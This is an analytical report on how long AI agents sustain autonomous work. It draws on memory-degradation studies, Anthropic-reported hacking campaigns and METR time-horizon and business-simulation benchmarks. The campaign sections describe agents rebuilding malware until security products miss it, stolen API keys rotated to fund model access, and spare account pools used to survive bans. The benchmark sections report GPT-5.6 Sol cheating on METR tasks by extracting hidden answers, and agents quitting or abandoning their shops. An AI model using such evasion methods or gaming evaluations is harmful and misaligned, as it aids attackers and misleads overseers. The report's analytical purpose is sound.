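Repeated rewriting makes a model's notes less reliable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had it write general lessons from the correct solutions and revise the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it kept solving every puzzle through 50 rounds. The correct information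 was available both times, so the damage came from revising the notes piece by piece. Each revision dropped some details and made some rules too broad, and the next revision started from the result. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for one part of this problem, the survival of a false claim when a model rewrites a memory that contains it.

Newer agents that managed their own notes followed a similar curve. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their memories as they liked over 400 steps. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

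| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without memory. If this pattern carries over, an agent that maintains its own notes for weeks could improve at first and then decline, and a short test wouldn't show the decline.

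The finding probably carries over only in part. The puzzle notes were general lessons, which are easy to distort. GTG-1002's files mostly contained particular facts, such as which login opens which machine, and an agent can copy these from one file to the next without rephrasing them. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents allowed to keep the original records mostly did so, and scored about twice as high as agents that had to condense everything into lessons.

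Deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can relearn the same mistake from logs of what it did while following the rule. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that a server locks users out after one failed login. It then never tries twice, and a later session could read the log and conclude that trying once is the proven method. Deleting the original note would leave that behaviour in the log.

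Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared agents that stored the guidance they had derived with agents that discarded it after each task and kept only the logs. Discarding it raised success in all four comparisons, by between 3 and 28 percentage points, which supports keeping logs over keeping guidance. The evidence that mistakes regenerate in the way they describe is weaker, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. Logs can also pass on errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which an agent retrieves a faulty record, imitates it and stores the result as another record. Human inspection doesn't keep all the faulty records out.

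Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted mistakes in 144 conversations with small models. A mistake could enter through the stored memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Its influence generally declined as the conversation went on, but it lasted longer when it had entered through memory. Correcting the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. An operator who corrects an agent in conversation but doesn't correct its notes therefore probably leaves most of the error in place.

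A simple model shows when errors multiply and when they die out. Let $F_k$ be the number of false entries in the notes after session *k*. Each session adds *b* new false entries, and each existing one gives rise to *r* more on average. A check at the end of the session then removes each false entry with probability *c*:

$$F_k = (1-c)\bigl[(1+r)F_{k-1} + b\bigr]$$

Suppose each session adds ten notes, of which 5% are false, so *b* is 0.5. If nobody checks the notes and errors aren't copied, 20 sessions leave 10 false notes. If each false note produces 0.1 more per session, the total rises to about 29 and keeps growing faster. Adding a check that catches 20% of false notes per session reduces the total to about 3, and it never goes much higher.

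The number stays bounded whenever *c* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*), which is about 9% in this example. The numbers are invented, but the threshold is low for any modest value of *r*, so even a mediocre check can keep the notes usable if it runs after every session. Fading has a similar effect because an error that no longer influences the agent stops producing new ones.

In the model, a check is equally likely to catch any false entry, which is unlikely to be true in a hacking campaign. Anyone who tries a login that was wrongly recorded as working will discover the error immediately, but a false entry that a server holds nothing of value gives everyone a reason not to look again, so it could stay in the notes until the campaign ends.

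## Keeping an operation running for weeks

An operator who restarts failed runs and keeps usable notes can get an agent from one session to the next. Over several weeks, an operation also loses or uses up resources that notes can't replace. The AI company closes an account, a bill falls due, a victim changes a password, or security software starts detecting the group's tools.

### What a campaign uses up

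Operators of a long campaign have to keep renewing their model access, funds, servers, tools, and working logins to victims' systems. Someone also has to keep deciding what to do next. Operators get model access through an account or an access key, which is a code that lets a program use a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner.

Suppose an operation stops whenever one of those four resources is missing. Each lasts *L* days on average, takes *R* days to replace and fails independently of the others. The operation then has everything it needs for this share of the time:

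$$\left(\frac{L}{L+R}\right)^4$$

In an example with invented numbers, if *L* is 21 days, something runs out after about five days of normal running. The operation then runs 69% of the time if a replacement takes two days, and more than 99% of the time if a spare is ready within an hour. Collecting spare accounts and servers in advance can therefore keep an operation running much more of the time.

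In September 2026, Anthropic published several cases with enough detail to see who or what did the replacing.

### Running on other people's access keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, worked alone and ran the campaign for a month, using only stolen keys to access the AI model. A program the hacker had built searched for keys that their owners had left exposed, tested them and spread requests across those that worked. The owners paid for the hacker's use of the model, and their own traffic helped hide it.

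The hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. Agents did much of the scouting and code review, and vetted findings from different AI models. But using the stolen keys for a political campaign required a political aim, which Anthropic attributes to the hacker.

Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They stole AI access keys from victims during break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. They also continued attacking a non-profit organisation they had already breached, and one affiliate kept building an online shop for stolen card details.

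The three weeks are therefore how long a key kept working, and the attackers used it for several separate jobs in that time. Individual jobs were much shorter. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

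A supply of new victims kept the group busy between these bursts. One member used ten rented machines to search 1.8 million phone apps for logins that developers had left in the code. The system tested the logins it found and sent the working ones to a chat group. Most of that member's confirmed breaches began with this search or a similar one of code-sharing sites.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that retested its agents' findings, automated the switch from its own model access keys to a victim's whenever it obtained them. After setting this up, an operator no longer has to step in each time a key becomes available.

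### Agents that rebuilt detected tools

GTG-20006 automated much more of the renewal work. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

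The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and checked again. The group had designed them to repeat this until no product detected it. Other AI workflows registered domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, then copied more files.

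In its account of the email campaigns, Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the "skills", files of instructions that steered these workflows. That account may not cover the whole operation. During break-ins, a person made each targeting decision.

Microsoft (2026) tracks the group as Storm-2945 and has seen its AI-assisted operations since February 2026. From early May, the group also redirected hotel Wi-Fi users to its own servers, and it was still doing so when Microsoft published its findings on 31 July. Microsoft thanks Anthropic for its help with the investigation, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

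These dates cover nearly six months of AI-assisted spying, but neither company says how long the rebuilding loop ran without a person changing it. Microsoft saw the group revise its main malicious program rapidly. An automatic loop could explain this, but so could a programmer using AI in the ordinary way. Anthropic writes that attackers can now outpace defenders' detections "at least in theory".

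Microsoft also describes the control panel from which people ran the hotel campaign. It could give several operators separate accounts and showed whether each supporting server was still working. Operators could choose what to collect from each victim or use a step-by-step form to build a new version of the malware. The group evidently expected people to keep making choices throughout the campaign, even if agents prepared many of the options.

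On 16 July, Microsoft began to see part of the hotel campaign use a different trick, in which victims unknowingly approved the attackers' login. The group had used this trick before, but not on hotel guests. Knowing whether an operator or an agent thought of this mid-campaign change would be very informative, but Microsoft doesn't say.

### Work that continued while the owners were away

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Its campaign memory held target lists, stolen logins, standing instructions and the state of each attack, so a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign. A lead agent often divided scouting and other work among many agents running in parallel.

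Thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule, downloading public material such as US military documents, government contract notices and social media posts. Another process summarised and scored the material, then sent digests to a portal where people could read them. Anthropic says no person was involved while the agents ran.

The group also had agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. An agent examined a product, guessed where a flaw might be, tested the guess on a copy in the group's lab and revised its attempt until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own lab.

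Both the collection and the flaw research kept running while their owners were away, but Anthropic doesn't say in its report for how long. If the owners were only asleep, the agents had to run unaided for only a night, but if they were on holiday, someone must have prepared the system for expired logins, full disks and stalled runs, or the agents must have dealt with these themselves.

It also isn't clear how many people maintained the system. Anthropic says that two *of* the operators were undergraduates, and describes a team running several lines of work in parallel. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the flaw research to two undergraduates, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes the operation to two students. Based on Anthropic's account, the team was probably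 larger than these stories suggest, with more people available to keep the operation running.

The operators mainly developed the system, read its output and took part in break-ins. The agents had some influence on targeting, because each round of scouting added its findings to the memory and widened the next search. But the scouting covered foreign governments, while the operators concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China, so people seem to have decided which candidates to pursue.

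### How autonomous the September cases were

Claude's autonomy varies widely across Anthropic's cases. Some people used Claude in conversation to help write malicious software or surveillance tools. Others, such as GTG-20006, had it run commands on victims' networks while a person chose each target. In GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, groups of agents worked "for hours or days at a time" with minimal human input, scouting several victims at once, breaking in and stealing data.

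GTG-50029's campaign lasted a month, much longer than hours or days. Anthropic describes only the scheduled jobs as having no human involvement: GTG-10007's collection fleet, and GTG-20006's renewal of access tokens and copying of cloud files. GTG-20006 relied on a person for targeting but not for token renewal, so a single autonomy rating for a whole group can be misleading.

Anthropic adds that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them and remained heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from stolen data. It also warns against treating an AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

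The table shows who or what supplied the main needs of the four campaigns:

| | Model access | Servers and tools | Victims' logins | Choice of aims and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029 | Software that rotated stolen keys | The hacker, with Claude's help | Tools planted on victims' websites | The hacker |
| GTG-50014 | Keys stolen during break-ins | The operators, with Claude's help | Automated searches and theft during break-ins | The operators |
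| GTG-20006 | Not reported | AI workflows | Scheduled renewal and new thefts | The operator |
| GTG-10007 | Not reported | The operators, with Claude's help | Theft during break-ins, saved in the campaign memory | The operators, from a list that scouting agents helped to expand |

The last column depends least on software, which may reflect both what agents could do and what operators wanted. A spy agency has its own intelligence priorities and a criminal wants to keep the money, so neither has much reason to let even a very capable agent choose the aim.

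These campaigns also weren't typical of hackers who use AI. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 54 (6.5%) used a model to help move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, while 67% used one to write malicious software. Their data end in March 2026, so the share using AI inside networks may have grown since. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so we can't tell how many less visible campaigns resemble these four.

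### Repeating a job and pursuing a plan

A scheduled job repeats the same procedure, and a failed run usually loses only that run's output. An agent with a changing plan has to decide what to do next based on what has happened so far, so a mistake in the first week can ruin the fourth week's work. If you could swap an operation's Tuesday work with its Friday work and it made no difference, the operation is repeating a job, even if it lasts for months.

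An operation can last for months without requiring any one agent to stay on course that long. Suppose each of GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents runs once a day for 90 days, and each run has a 95% chance of success. About 1,110 of the 1,170 runs would succeed, and the group would get most of the material it wanted. If one agent instead had to complete 90 daily steps in order, with the same chance of success at each step and nobody to repair failures, it would have about a 1% chance of finishing.

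If a website changes its layout or a login expires, every later run of a scheduled task can fail. So if a schedule keeps working for months, either somebody or something maintained it, or nothing important changed.

A fake-news operation in Bangladesh, GTG-54006, is the clearest example of repetition. One person ran it through 29 Claude accounts. A program requested batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, the equivalent of 100 batches. No batch needed to build on the one before it. The influence operations that loaded the same doctrine into hundreds of sessions were similar in this respect.

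An operation can also reach a very large scale through repetition, without a long plan. A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and handled about 2.36 million messages. Each persona had to keep track of its own conversation, but all of them followed the same fixed stages set out in the instructions. Users bought credits to continue chatting, so the scheme brought in money as it ran. The studio still had to recruit real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make.

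GTG-10007 did both kinds of work. Its collection fleet repeated a job. Its flaw research and scouting were less repetitive, because agents added to a body of knowledge that later rounds could use, so the order of the days mattered. But the aim and the procedure stayed the same, and Anthropic gives no example of agents dropping an unpromising line of research and choosing another on their own.

GTG-20006's rebuilding loop also repeated a fixed procedure, although each repair could require a new idea. It had an unusually clear test of success, since a security product either recognised the software or didn't. An agent with such a test can work for a long time without a record of the campaign's purpose. Microsoft says that Midnight Blizzard's objectives rarely change, so the operator could also write instructions that stayed useful for months.

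The GTG-50014 attackers gave agents general goals, such as getting data out of a system, and let them work out the details and keep trying until they finished. This requires planning, because the agents have to adapt to each network they enter. In the examples with reported times, however, each job took between a few hours and a day and a half, and the attackers then moved on to a new job against another victim.

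GTG-50029's campaign is the best candidate for a plan that developed over weeks. It moved from breaking into websites to combining the stolen data with older leaks, and then to publishing a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. The later stages depended on the earlier ones. But the hacker was involved throughout, and Anthropic describes agents carrying out parts of the campaign rather than setting its direction.

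GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using one successful method with small changes for each target. It also tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Looking for a new route after each failure is what we would expect from a persistent planner. But Anthropic attributes the goal of reaching the model to the human operators and doesn't say how many of the routes the agents proposed, so we can't tell how much of the planning was the agents' own.

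Anthropic's cases contain good evidence of agents adapting for hours or days, and of automated jobs continuing for longer, but no clear example of an agent revising its own plan for weeks without a person. This doesn't show that agents couldn't do it, since operators were there to step in.

### What happened when Anthropic banned the accounts

A ban cuts off an operation's access to a model but leaves most of its other resources in place. What happens next depends partly on whether the operator has replacement access.

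In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave covert access to Claude to researchers in unsupported countries, including virologists doing potentially dangerous work. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. The platform also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, so its users didn't depend on one provider.

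Operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had prepared replacement accounts in advance. According to Anthropic, they used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. This is close to, or the same as, the case in the earlier calculation where a spare is available within an hour. Even a group without a second pool may have some time to react. GTG-1002 may have had such time during the ten days over which Anthropic banned its accounts.

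Some tools that banned users had built with Claude could run without it. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on the customer's own computers with local AI models, so the ban ended Claude's help with development but didn't shut the platform down. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guided weapons had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

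Anthropic reports bans or disruption for the four hacking campaigns but doesn't say whether the operators returned. A ban is an awkward remedy against someone like GTG-50029, who used keys stolen from legitimate customers. Cancelling one key would stop the hacker from using it, but the hacker's program could look for another.

Work that is already scheduled or deployed may also continue after the account that produced it is banned. The Bangladeshi operator had a program that queued YouTube videos at least a month ahead, so queued videos could still have appeared after the ban unless YouTube removed them. GTG-20006's malicious software on victims' computers communicated with the group's own servers, so losing access to Claude wouldn't have disconnected it. But the loop that rebuilt the software would have stopped until someone connected it to another model.

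## How long agents stay on course alone

Operators could step in during the misuse campaigns, so we can't tell from those cases how long the agents would have stayed on course alone. Researchers have tested this more directly with harmless work. Some give an agent a self-contained task and check whether it finishes. Others have it run a simulated business for a year and count the money at the end. The results seem to conflict. The best agents can now finish software tasks that take an expert about a week, but in one simulated year of online selling, the best result was about a quarter of what three beginners achieved.

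### What a time horizon measures

The best-known tests of agents on self-contained tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR times most of its tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning or security to complete them as quickly as they can. These testers have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person four hours and another nine counts as a six-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who gave up might have needed the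 longest. But the testers also start each task unfamiliar with the project, like new hires, and METR thinks that someone who already knew it would usually be faster.

An agent then gets six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *P* is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

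The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

METR's time horizon also doesn't show how many days an agent can keep going. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A scheduled collection job like GTG-10007's could therefore run for months using agents with short time horizons. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

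METR's staff also do some of the work that operators did in the campaigns. They choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures, and they often restart runs because the testing system breaks or a task needs fixing. They also provide the computer, the access and the goal. A time horizon is therefore evidence of what an agent can do within a run when people handle nearly everything outside it.

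### From sixteen hours to a working week

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks in a test, few tasks remain that could show the limit of its ability.

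The human times for long tasks are also shaky. The set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. For the others, it estimated how long an expert would take.

Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In a note on its own methods, METR (2026) reported that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would raise the 80% ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

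A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for an operation that has to get many stretches of work right. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, METR's formula simplifies to *P* = 16/(16 + *t*), with *t* in hours:

| Length of task for a human expert | Chance that the agent completes it |
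|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |
| 160 hours | 9% |

The values at the ends of this table are only rough estimates, because METR has few very long tasks and doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks.

These chances also average over very different tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Relaunching the same agent would have helped only with the mixed third, which supports the earlier point that a restart won't fix the cause of many failures.

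Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon in March would have reached about 50 hours by September, so the one-week figure is in line with the Mythos result.

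Agents have completed even longer projects when they could easily check their progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research institute Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR, agents have completed tasks that would take a person weeks, including recreating a 16,000-line program. The agent can presumably compare its program's behaviour with the original's at any point, so it can catch mistakes early.

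Agents do worse without such a check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, reports that they performed significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a week-long horizon on software tasks probably overstates how long an agent could pursue an aim if nobody can test its progress along the way.

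### Unaided work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for the research tasks that its own staff hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates of how many the agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls more slowly with task length than it would if fatal errors occurred at a constant rate. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of finishing it. The October figure of 46% would drop to 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents managed 35%. The March figure of 23% would drop to about 5%, but they managed 13%. The agents may have recovered from many errors. The figures may also mix easy tasks, which an agent finishes at almost any length, with tasks it can't do at all. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest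 that this mix explains at least part of the slower decline.

Completion rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* range from 69% for communication and 58% for analysis to 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring a training run is similar to noticing that an agent has failed, so current agents may be able to take over much of that function, although about one in five monitoring assignments went wrong or needed a person.

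Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise since March may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of it, and the success rate will go up even if the agents don't improve. The rate could also fall as agents improve, if people start delegating harder work.

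Agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone, while METR's tests imply a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 40 hours. Naam compares the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability. He estimates 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those forecasts are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the gap is too large for the extrapolation to explain.

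Several differences between the tests could produce such a gap:

- METR writes self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that software can score. A colleague's request may be vague or even impossible.
- METR's human testers don't know the project. Someone who does might work up to ten times as fast, as Naam notes, so the same task would count as much shorter inside a company.
- A researcher at OpenAI can step in as soon as an agent seems to be going wrong. The task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have recovered ten minutes later.

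As in the misuse campaigns, people who can always step in may do so more often than the agent needs. OpenAI's figures therefore probably understate what agents could do alone. METR's figures probably overstate what they could do alone on ordinary, messy work.

### A simulated year in business

Running a business is harder to score as a single task because it never ends and early choices limit later ones. That makes it closer to a campaign whose plan changes over time.

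In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages and, according to Epoch AI, many millions of tokens. That is far more than a context window holds, so the agent has to rely on notes. A model's score is its final account balance, averaged over five runs.

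Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulation, but no person has earned that much. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, or 13% of the estimate. Stronger models have come out since, but when Epoch AI described the benchmark in mid-2026, the top models were still earning only a small fraction of the estimate.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which includes a measured human score, gave agents a simulated online shop with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for 50 products from a catalogue of almost 99,000. The agent could act every twelve simulated hours, or 730 times in the year. Each order used up cash immediately, but the customer's payment arrived later. Refunds and bad reviews also came later, so the agent had to connect them to its earlier decisions.

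The team tested eight models, each with two scaffolds and three runs per combination, for 48 runs in total. The ReAct scaffold gives the model little more than the shop's tools. Hermes adds memory, planning, code execution and stored skills. For comparison, three people with no experience of online selling ran the same shop. A simple program also ran it, checking it daily, dropping products that weren't selling and replacing them using a market report.

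| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Share of human average | Orders | Activity in the quietest 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217.6 | 100% | 9,442 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 27.3% | 1,929 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 24% | 3,251 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.9 | 19% | 996 | 99% |
| Simple program | 24.5 | 11% | 1,605 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReAct | 6.6 | 3% | 450 | 31% |

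The last column shows the share of opportunities in which the agent acted during its least active month. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was almost as active as the people all year but finished with less than a fifth of their assets, so an agent can evidently stay busy for a year without staying on course. Its problem seems to have been a failure to grow, since it had about a tenth as many orders as the people, who also accepted lower profit margins and far more fines.

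The simple program finished ahead of six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. It had no plan, but it never stopped checking the shop. When a job is mostly repeating a sensible procedure, an operator might do better with a script than with a mediocre agent that stops following the procedure.

The scaffold mattered almost as much as the model. Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and for Qwen3.7-Max they almost tripled. That model's three runs with Hermes varied widely, so the winning score of 27.3% could easily have been higher or lower.

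The sample of three people is small, but a gap this large between beginners and agents would probably remain in a larger one. All the models are now at least a generation old. Several members of the team work for Alibaba, which makes the winning Qwen model and owns the marketplace that supplied the data.

A model's return can look much more impressive when there are no human players to compare it with. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online selling, GPT-5.6 Sol turned a stake of 100,000 into about 1.43 million, roughly 14 times as much. In MerchantBench, the same model multiplied its opening money by about 14 with one scaffold and 18 with the other, while the human players multiplied theirs by 73. The two simulated markets differ, so we can't infer how people would do in *E-Commerce Bench*, but the MerchantBench results show that a fourteenfold return doesn't necessarily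 mean good management.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. In *YC-Bench*, where an agent runs a simulated startup for a year, hostile clients were the main cause of failure, accounting for 47% of bankruptcies. Only three of the 12 models consistently ended with more than their starting capital. An agent in a real operation would also face people trying to deceive or stop it, and these results suggest that strong average performance wouldn't protect it.

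*YC-Bench* tests agents in a simulation that cuts old text from their context, after which they can keep information only in a scratchpad. How much an agent used the scratchpad predicted its success better than anything else the team measured. However, more capable models may simply take better notes, so the notes themselves may not explain all of the difference in success.

### How agents go off course

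In the first Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, every model had some runs that fell apart, and agents rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that an order had arrived, couldn't sell the missing goods and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it and kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a cybercrime. The breakdowns didn't cluster around when the context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

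On average, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than twice as much as the one person who tried the simulation. The typical agent of 2025 was therefore fairly good at running a simple shop, but any single run could fail.

The best models have since become much steadier. In MerchantBench, the standard deviation across GPT-5.6 Sol's three ReAct runs was only 3.3% of their average result. Shi and colleagues describe no breakdowns as strange as the one involving the FBI. But in *E-Commerce Bench*, four models still went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two runs of GPT-5.5 had ended by day 17, before any money from sales had come in.

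More often, agents now fail slowly, and some gradually stop acting. Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct took at least one action in 68% of its opportunities to act in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, although it still had useful options, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities.

Other agents keep working but attend to fewer and fewer things. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active with ReAct, checks on suppliers rose from 14% to 34% of its remaining actions. It reacted when a supplier changed a price or withdrew a product, but rarely looked for new products or investigated why sales were poor. Agents may naturally drift this way because a supplier's message calls for an immediate response, while nothing alerts them to a missed opportunity.

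Feedback that arrives late is easy to ignore for a similar reason. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced refunds and complaints to the product responsible and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected products on sale. The human players went further than any of the agents. They removed a popular but faulty product, then searched for a similar one to keep the customers who wanted it.

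People also changed their strategy when their circumstances changed. At the start, both people and agents could afford only cheap goods. By the last three months, the people were stocking products that cost between 59 and 91 yuan on average, up from between 43 and 53. Several of the models kept stocking goods at about the same prices all year, which was sensible at first, but they continued even after they had the cash for more expensive ones.

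False beliefs are the hardest failures to catch when acting on them hides the evidence against them. In one simulation run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Each product had its own demand, so removing one only lost its sales. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It never saw the sales it would have made, and nothing in its memory contradicted its belief.

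On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max incorrectly recalled that the simulation ended on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop, with 83 days left. It corrected the error only after day 285 had passed. A supervisor could have fixed this with one sentence, and probably several of the other failures almost as quickly. Someone who looked at the shop once a month would have asked why it was down to three products.

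The earlier section on memory described how a stored error can multiply. Judging from these runs, an agent may also stop looking for errors, and better notes would not fix that.

### Agents in charge of real shops

A simulation can only contain the problems its designers thought of. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers by chat, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

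According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Someone pointed out that discounts for Anthropic's employees made little sense, since nearly all its customers were employees. Claudius understood the criticism and announced a reasonable plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

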